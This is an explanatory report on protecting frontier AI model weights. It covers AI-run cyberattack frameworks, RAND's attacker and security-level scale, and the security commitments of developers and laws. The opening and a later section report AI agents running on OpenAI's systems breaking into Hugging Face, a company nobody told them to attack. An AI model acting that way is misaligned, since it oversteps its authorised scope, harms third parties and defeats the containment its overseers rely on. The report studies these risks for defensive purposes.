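AI agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face without human attackers. METR reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part.

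AI-run attacks became much more common in the autumn. Attackers began using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI models run ordinary hacking tools, examine the results and decide what to try next. Many of these frameworks began as legitimate products for testing an organisation's own defences. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by November the agency had responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

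The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, the best-known framework. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for several campaigns, and how successful they look depends heavily on what one counts. After a compromise at the software supplier ConnectWise, a group aligned with China tried to get into more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised. A Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine.

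The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breaches by Vapor Panda in 11 days. Both outlets cite the security company CrowdStrike. Both figures could be true, since "at least nine" is a minimum, but they don't give a useful success rate.

Criminals have used the same tool successfully. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The FBI found that in some intrusions the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

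These attackers mostly use familiar methods. CISA says the frameworks add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit. The NCSC came to a similar view in its annual review for the year to August 2026. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that the NCSC had seen in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. That year ended before most of the ARTEX attacks, but the NCSC repeated the judgement in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default passwords, leaked credentials and misconfigured infrastructure among the weaknesses that the frameworks were exploiting.

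One possible exception is a claim by Amazon, relayed by Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, that Chinese hackers used a framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. If Amazon is right, attackers have begun to use AI for at least some of the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy. But this is a single allegation, and a zero-day in a university's software may be much easier to find than one in a modern phone.

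Nobody yet knows how far AI is responsible for the overall rise in attacks. Greig also cites incident response firms that saw 30% to 100% more breaches over a month than a year earlier, but they counted breaches of every kind. Attribution to AI can also be loose. Britain's prime minister said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November was AI-enabled. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government inferred this from the attack's speed and nature, and that the prime minister did not describe what the AI had done.

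### What defenders have gained

The same ability to find flaws also helps the people who fix them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year competition for automated defence in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

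Later models have found many more. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser while working with Mozilla, the browser's maker, for two weeks. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 that Mythos Preview had identified. An attacker who had been saving one of those flaws has now lost it. Such losses matter to states, which keep stocks of zero-days.

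Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about what they let an AI do. An attacker's agent can fail hundreds of times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a working system causes the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent. This caution slows defenders down. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

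AI developers are better placed than most defenders to benefit from AI. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, and a frontier developer can use its newest model before anyone outside the company has it.

Developers have also tried to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their strongest models. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, chosen largely because they build or maintain important software. OpenAI released the Astra models more widely, but with guardrails against cyberattacks. AISI had removed these guardrails for its tests.

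These restrictions probably delay attackers by months. Haigh cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Bengio and colleagues estimated a much longer gap, of a year, from 2025 figures. Many attackers already work without frontier models. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly relied on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were cheap, capable enough and had no observable guardrails when the user described the work as a security test.

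Restricted release also depends on keeping the weights secret. A stolen copy of Astra with its safeguards removed would be close to the version that AISI tested. Weights become more useful to hackers as models get better at hacking. But if open-weight models are only four to six months behind, the advantage from stealing weights would be brief.

### Which attackers gain most

Attackers with little skill appear to have gained the most so far. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. A criminal who could never have hired an expert for 20 hours can now afford AI that does part of the expert's job.

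Roth thinks the larger change is in whom attackers target. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they worked on valuable targets, and everyone else faced little more than automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to study an ordinary company's old web addresses and forgotten services one by one. Frontier developers were already valuable targets, so his argument applies less to them than to their smaller suppliers and customers. Agents do make a neglected second copy of the weights more dangerous, since the FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding weaknesses in overlooked systems.

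AI's effect on the strongest states is harder to judge. They already had expert teams, so AI adds proportionally less to what they can do, although it lets those teams take on more targets. An intelligence service would presumably keep its experts and give them the models, so the most relevant measurement would be how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI did not measure this for the Astra models. Zero Energy gives some reason to expect a large benefit, because the models did original research on protected systems, which is work that states spend heavily on.

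Current frameworks also trade stealth for speed, while states are good at staying hidden. The SVR's operation through SolarWinds went undetected for at least 15 months. Speed is less useful for stealing weights than for stealing a customer database, because an attacker who gains privileged access in three hours may still need days to get the weights out, and a noisy intrusion is likely to attract attention in that time. Future agents may be quieter, but AISI's published results can't show how quickly that is changing, because its test ranges have had no defenders trying to detect the agents.

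None of these measurements covers insiders, physical access or hardware. AISI's tasks and ranges involve attacking software over a network, so they don't show whether AI makes it easier to recruit an engineer, enter a data centre or tamper with a chip. Linwei Ding and Peter Williams used access their employers had given them, and a better hacking tool would have helped them little.

A few hints suggest that AI could affect the risk from insiders. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon saw attackers use real-time deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, and a similar technique might help an impostor pass a remote job interview. The NCSC has also warned about staff who move sensitive data to personal devices to use AI tools their employer has not approved.

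The Hugging Face break-in is more direct evidence for Thiergart's view that developers should treat their own models as possible insiders. The agents responsible were already running on OpenAI's systems and attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. No one has reported that they stole any weights, but a developer that gives similar agents access to its research machines would be relying on the same kind of containment that failed in July.

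## How does RAND's scale match attackers to security levels?

AI can give a lone criminal some of the abilities of an expert team, so a developer has to be clear about whether its defences were built to stop the criminal or the team. RAND's scale gives developers and governments a common way to describe this. It sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and pairs each class with a level of defence that should stop it.

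Nevo, Lahav and colleagues built the scale for RAND in four steps, described in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined the classes of attack, listed the routes to the weights, estimated which classes could use which routes, and assembled a set of defences for each class. Much of this depended on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were government national security staff, and the rest were security specialists or AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers.

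### Five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a single operation, so the same organisation can appear in several classes. An experienced hacker's completely untargeted attacks count as OC1. Nevo and colleagues think the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but save OC5 operations for the few targets they care about most.

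| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
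| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, including spies and specialists in physical entry | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

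The budgets cover only what the attacker spends on the operation itself. The OC4 budget is $100,000 per person for a year, which would pay for little more than a salary. A state's main advantage over a criminal gang is therefore the resources it already has, such as a stock of zero-days.

OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher and a gang of ten professionals. The researcher has much less money and hacking skill, but may already have access to the weights. RAND groups them because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. Linwei Ding at Google and Peter Williams at L3Harris both belong in OC3.

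The headcounts are a rough guide to capability and can mislead if taken literally. Stuxnet's small team of core developers would fit OC3, for example, but OC4 or OC5 better describes the whole operation, which used zero-days and inside knowledge of the plant.

AI makes the classes harder to apply. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra through AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, well within an OC1 attacker's budget. The range had no human defenders, so this doesn't prove that an amateur could steal from an AI company. But RAND defines each class by comparison with a team of a certain size and skill. An amateur whose software does the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation, however little he pays for it. The scale's creators write in an essay for IFP, an American think tank, that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources.

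### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

Nevo and colleagues collected candidate attack routes from published work and from the experts, then looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real system. Routes without such evidence needed the experts' backing. They included several attacks specific to AI because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, and a few advanced methods used by states because several experts vouched for undisclosed cases.

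RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system altogether. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Physical access has the most routes, with seven that range from planting a portable device to a military takeover. Some physical attacks cost very little. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

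Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes, and the study gives hundreds of examples from attacks on all kinds of organisations. These examples show that an attack has worked somewhere, but not that it would reach a frontier model's weights.

### Scoring the routes

Nevo and colleagues then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. Experts gave estimates, commented on drafts and debated the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a judgement of where expert opinion centred rather than a calculated average.

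Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, the lowest of the five levels. If a route consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the target has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The attacker must also be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, which probably explains why a military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5. Each score is for the most capable attacker in the class and describes what was feasible when the experts gave their views, not later.

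The table gives the scores for eight of the routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure second copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an insider or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a planted candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
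| Reaching a disconnected network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ignoring a route that scores 1 is still risky. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attackers who try. If each of ten independent operations has a 10% chance of success, which scores 1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A frontier developer probably attracts more attempts than the average technology company.

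### From scores to defences

Security levels SL1 to SL5 have the same numbers as the attackers they should stop. A defence against an attack route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route.

Side-channel attacks are one example. A running computer gives off faint electromagnetic signals, and an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes work out from them what the machine is processing. Attackers in classes OC1 to OC3 score 1 on this route, OC4 attackers score 2 and OC5 attackers score 3. The defences therefore begin at SL4, where RAND asks for protection against the simplest attacks that use leaked signals. Because OC5 attackers are better at this, SL5 adds stronger measures, such as injecting noise and delaying operations to disguise their timing.

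The experts disagreed about side channels more than about most other routes. If they had settled on a 2 for OC3, the defence would have moved down to SL3, and a 1 for OC4 would have moved it up to SL5. A one-point change in a rounded estimate can determine whether a company that only wants to stop criminals has to shield its machines.

Across the full table, the rule calls for defences against ten routes at SL1, a further five at SL2, a further 14 at SL3, a further eight at SL4 and one more, military takeover, at SL5. Nevo and colleagues write that eight routes are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but their table lists nine, so they may have left military takeover out of their count.

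SL5 is much harder to reach than SL4, even though it adds only one route, because OC5 attackers are better at the routes that OC4 attackers already use. They score higher on 24 of the 38 routes. For example, they score 4 for reaching a disconnected network, while OC4 attackers score 2. The rule sets the level at which a defence should first appear, but not how strong it has to be.

The scores also don't show that the recommended defences would work, since RAND assumed a victim at SL1 for nearly all of them. RAND chose the defences by combining the rule with existing guidance and repeated consultation with the experts, rather than applying the rule mechanically. For example, individual zero-days score 2 for OC2, which would call for a defence at SL2, but RAND doesn't tell defenders to assume that attackers have zero-days until SL3.

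### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible settings: multifactor login, a record of who has opened sensitive files, and reasonably prompt software updates. Nevo and colleagues think it can be relied on only against the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, a company applies good security practice everywhere. It keeps weights only on servers, never on researchers' laptops, and monitors the copies. It also stores encryption keys in a dedicated system and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, who are one of the biggest risks.

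SL3 is designed for an attacker who has some access or ability that the defender did not expect. The main response is to reduce the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could try to get in. Staff use the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company sets up decoy systems to expose intruders and runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also gives an elite outside team access to its designs and code so they can look for ways in. Suppliers, including the air conditioning provider, must be secure too.

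At SL4, defending against states begins to change how the company works. A state may have many zero-days, so the company stops relying on software alone at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and confidential computing protects the weights in use. The company bans devices near the weights, occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors.

At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Everyone who enters the site is supervised. Software and hardware come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. They wrote that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly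 be claimed" to do so.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. If the layers were independent and an attacker had a 30% chance of beating each one, the chance of beating two would be 9%, four 0.8% and eight less than 0.01%. The chances would be higher if an attacker could defeat several layers at once, as might an insider with broad access or a supplier whose product the company uses in more than one layer.

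### Where the experts disagreed

The experts Nevo and colleagues heard from largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the details of SL3, with some wanting the level slightly higher or lower and others wanting to add or remove a few measures. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 varied much more, from the view that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to the view that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

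Either of these views would make SL5 a waste of money. If SL3 stops everyone, SL5 is unnecessary, and if nothing hinders OC5, SL5 will fail. SL5 is worth paying for only if some attackers can beat SL3 but a better-defended company can still stop them.

The operations against Microsoft, FireEye and Kaspersky count against the claim that SL3 is enough, because all three companies had strong reasons to take security seriously. But nobody has shown that any of them met SL3, so this evidence isn't decisive. The claim that nothing hinders OC5 is harder to test, because a defender may never learn that a state tried and failed.

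The experts disagreed most where there is the least public evidence. Their views on ordinary hacking were fairly similar, but their views on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence varied widely. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most.

One such dispute was about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some experts told RAND that this was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. A limit can slow theft without blocking ordinary use because weights are much larger than a model's answers. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy, but the same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of answers every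 second. The limit is a bigger problem for a developer that needs to move weights or other large files between data centres.

### What has changed since 2024

Nevo and colleagues called their lists of defences a starting point for organisations to adapt and did not intend them as a standard. Two documents from 2026 are more prescriptive.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many organisations already use. The controls address 31 routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. The 2024 table has 29 routes on which OC3 attackers score above 1, so the two lists are close but not identical.

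A company should be able to put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months. That is fairly quick even compared with AI progress. In that time, the length of hacking task that models can complete would double between one and three times, at AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months. A developer that began when it first saw a new threat from criminals might be only a year late.

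SL5 takes longer to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants companies to prepare so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to operate at that level now.

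The draft from March 2026 therefore concentrates on what a company can't add quickly, such as buildings, chips and a trained workforce. Its controls come from ten families in the NIST catalogue and would be added to existing high-security requirements. The task force plans for an attacker in RAND's OC5 category, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. It mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose models would be extremely valuable to a rival state.

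Thiergart and colleagues would put the company's research and training on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights would sit in enclaves, isolated areas that each occupy a single site and run only code the company has tested and signed. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave but could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection would stop an attacker from sending out the weights even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

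Staff would face five grades of vetting and monitoring. Only people with the highest grade could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The buildings would follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding to keep signals from leaking out and normally no windows.

Chips are a particular reason to start early, because new hardware features take years to develop and AI companies would have to influence chipmakers' designs at the planning stage. The draft calls for AI chips that protect their own memory even when the computer around them is compromised. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers don't claim that their commercial designs withstand physical attack.

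Some of the plan may not work. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data, or whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If those connections can't, a company might be unable to train one model across several data centres, which would seriously limit a developer that has spread its chips across the country.

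SL5 may already be feasible for a narrower purpose, running finished models. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described protecting weights from the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. A month later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that developers could build SL5 sites for running finished models with proven technology. These sites would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Their connections would be limited, their software fixed and physical access restricted, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. They would fall far short of what a public service or a research laboratory needs. The sites are still a proposal, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

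RAND has also extended the scale to a developer's technical know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five classes of attacker but lists 44 attack routes. For model weights, bribery and extortion score 1 for OC1 and OC2. For know-how, the experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, since an employee can reveal a method in casual conversation. A company can choose different levels for the two, and the paper's example is SL4 for weights and the equivalent of SL2 for know-how. This makes sense if the company thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights, but a rival with its own chips could use stolen methods to train a competing model.

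### How far the scale rests on attacks already seen

The list of routes mostly reflects attacks that someone has carried out. The scores depend more on opinion, although Nevo and colleagues overruled experts when the evidence contradicted them, such as when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers who had already carried it out several times. These corrections tend to raise scores, because a lack of known cases can't prove that an attack is impossible. RAND thought the scores might still be too low, partly because so many state attacks stay secret.

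There is less evidence about which defences work than about what attackers can do. Attackers have bribed insiders and exploited zero-days, but this doesn't establish that four layers of security will stop a state or that two won't. The scale relies on expert judgement for that, and the experts disagreed.

Trends have only a small role in the scale. The 2024 table marks seven routes whose nature could change very rapidly: the five specific to AI, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking. It does not mark zero-days, although AI has since become much better at finding software flaws. If AI raised OC1's score for individual zero-days from 1 to 2, the rule would call for a defence at SL1 instead of SL2.

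The defences a level requires can therefore change. SL3 means whatever it takes to stop OC3 attackers, and the list of defences is only an estimate of that, which Nevo and colleagues expected to need correction. A company that adopted the whole 2024 list might no longer be at SL3 in 2027, even if it had kept everything in working order. A company that chooses SL3 also still has to decide whether to plan for OC3 attackers as they are today or as they will be when a new data centre opens.

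Thiergart and colleagues plan for 2028 or 2029, but they give the attacker the same staff and budget as RAND did in 2024. They mainly forecast a change in the target, expecting models that can automate AI research to be worth far more to a state. They assume that the attackers' expertise is years ahead of what is public, which leaves some room for better tools, but they do not quantify how much AI will have improved those tools by 2029.

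## What level of defence have AI developers and lawmakers chosen?

No law requires an AI developer to reach a particular level on RAND's scale, and none of the leading developers has promised SL5. For today's models, these developers mostly aim to stop criminals and some insiders. They describe stronger defences for future models that could automate AI research or help design new biological weapons, but they usually only recommend these defences or make them conditional on competitors doing the same.

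Developers set out these choices in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks, and Anthropic's scored highest. The company has also published an unusually detailed account of how it protects its weights.

### Anthropic's standard for today's models

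In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One part deals with misuse through the ordinary service and the other with theft of the weights. Anthropic designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help but, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it could no longer rule this out and wanted the protections working before it needed them.

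Anthropic's security standard requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks around zero-days. Anthropic excludes these attackers because it expects its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they can do.

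Under the standard, Anthropic promises protection against "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It does not promise protection against insiders who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access, or against insiders whom a state has compromised.

Anthropic introduced most of this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic explains its reasoning in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It says the weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak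 (a way of asking questions that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It adds that so few employees could steal the weights that they don't change the risk much.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, since anyone with an account can try one. But one employee can give a model to everybody by posting its weights online, as someone did with LLaMA's on 4chan. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall published weights. An outsider who takes over a privileged employee's account also gets much of that employee's access, so weak defences against insiders can help other attackers too.

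The change puts the target of Anthropic's ASL-3 below RAND's SL3 in one respect. SL3 is meant to stop an insider acting alone, but ASL-3 would not require protection against an engineer who has permission to work with the weights and decides to sell them.

Some of Anthropic's measures would still hinder that engineer. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until an intruder would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

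These were two of more than 100 new controls. Employees' computers run only approved software, and changes to the most sensitive code need additional review. Decoy systems help expose intruders. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic had gone further, proposing fake model weights as bait, several levels of staff clearance and sweeps of its premises for listening devices. By May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard.

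### What Anthropic now plans for stronger models

Anthropic originally intended to tighten security in steps. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

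Anthropic (2026) explained that it had put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost, but thought the later levels might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's policy now has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the columns differ most on models that could replace rare experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect these models with security roughly in line with SL4, while its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. A company can therefore follow its own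 plan exactly and still have much weaker security than it thinks the danger calls for.

The recommendation for models that could automate AI research is also SL4, together with controls that would restrain even the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan at that point consists of research into much stronger security and intensive monitoring of its internal AI work. SL4 may be too low for the recommendation's stated purpose of preventing theft from helping any team cause catastrophic harm, including teams backed by the strongest states. Those states might well make stealing such a model a top priority, and SL4 isn't meant to stop their top-priority operations.

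Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations that depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if one competitor has a similar model and poor protections.

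Anthropic publishes its more specific security goals in a roadmap, and says they are not hard commitments. The main goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Systems that capable might therefore arrive several months before the improvements are due.

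The roadmap also shows how Anthropic's view of isolated networks has changed. In spring 2026 the company began building a mock research environment under extreme security, with a first target of 15 May. It moved that date to 30 September to free staff for the more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and run workloads in it to measure how much productivity fell. It had not built matching physical security. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

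### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other developers

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommend security generally aligned with SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. They recommend SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could do the research with almost no human involvement. Since SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders or organised crime, Google DeepMind recommends a lower level than Anthropic has adopted for a broadly similar danger, a model that helps amateurs build weapons.

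The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical thresholds for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches High needs a matching standard of security. OpenAI lists what the standard covers, such as access control, suppliers, monitoring and audits, but does not name the attackers it should stop. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare the standard with RAND's scale or judge whether OpenAI has met it. The 2025 version left the security standard for Critical models to be written later.

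Both companies also allow themselves to do less. Google DeepMind describes its levels as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt something similar. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

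A few other developers stated their security goals in 2025. Microsoft said it would protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so almost any level of protection could meet its promise.

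DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among the twelve companies with frameworks. They have less to protect because they publish the weights of many of their models. But a developer that plans to release a model still has to secure it until then if it wants time to test it or to decide against releasing it. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with an adequate level of cybersecurity. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Most large American developers signed at least the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must meet the Act's requirements in another way.

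The code requires each signatory to write a "security goal" that lists the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers not backed by a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. A draft from March 2025 had set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final code dropped this minimum, so a developer can decide whether to plan for attacks by states.

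When setting the goal, the developer must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models, so a developer that expects to train a much more dangerous model next year has to take that into account. The code does not in the same way require a forecast of how much better attackers will be by then. It lists specific measures, including encrypted storage of weights, strict limits on access and checks on insiders, and it lets developers phase in their defences as a model becomes more capable.

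A model is exempt from the duty if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But because open models are perhaps four to six months behind, the duty may not last long for a model that its developer doesn't improve.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or insiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. A company therefore faces less legal risk if the promises in its framework are vague.

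SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it secretly for years without the theft qualifying as an incident. The European code is stricter on this point, because signatories must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about a serious security breach that involves the loss of weights.

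New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe cybersecurity protections that could reduce the risk from "sophisticated actors". It would also have required them to report any theft of weights that clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state's law specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

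| Developer or law | Attackers to stop | What calls for a higher level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, basic insiders and untargeted state attacks | Help with new chemical or biological weapons, or automated research; SL4 is a recommendation for the industry | Its own executives, with outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Those that SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | The model's ability in weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Google's own governance bodies |
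| OpenAI (2025) | Not named | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | An internal safety group, executives and a board committee |
| EU code of practice | The developer's choice, but at least non-state outsiders and insiders | Current and expected abilities of the developer's models | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Not named | The developer's choice | The state attorney general |
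| New York's RAISE Act | Not named | The developer's choice | A new state office and the attorney general |

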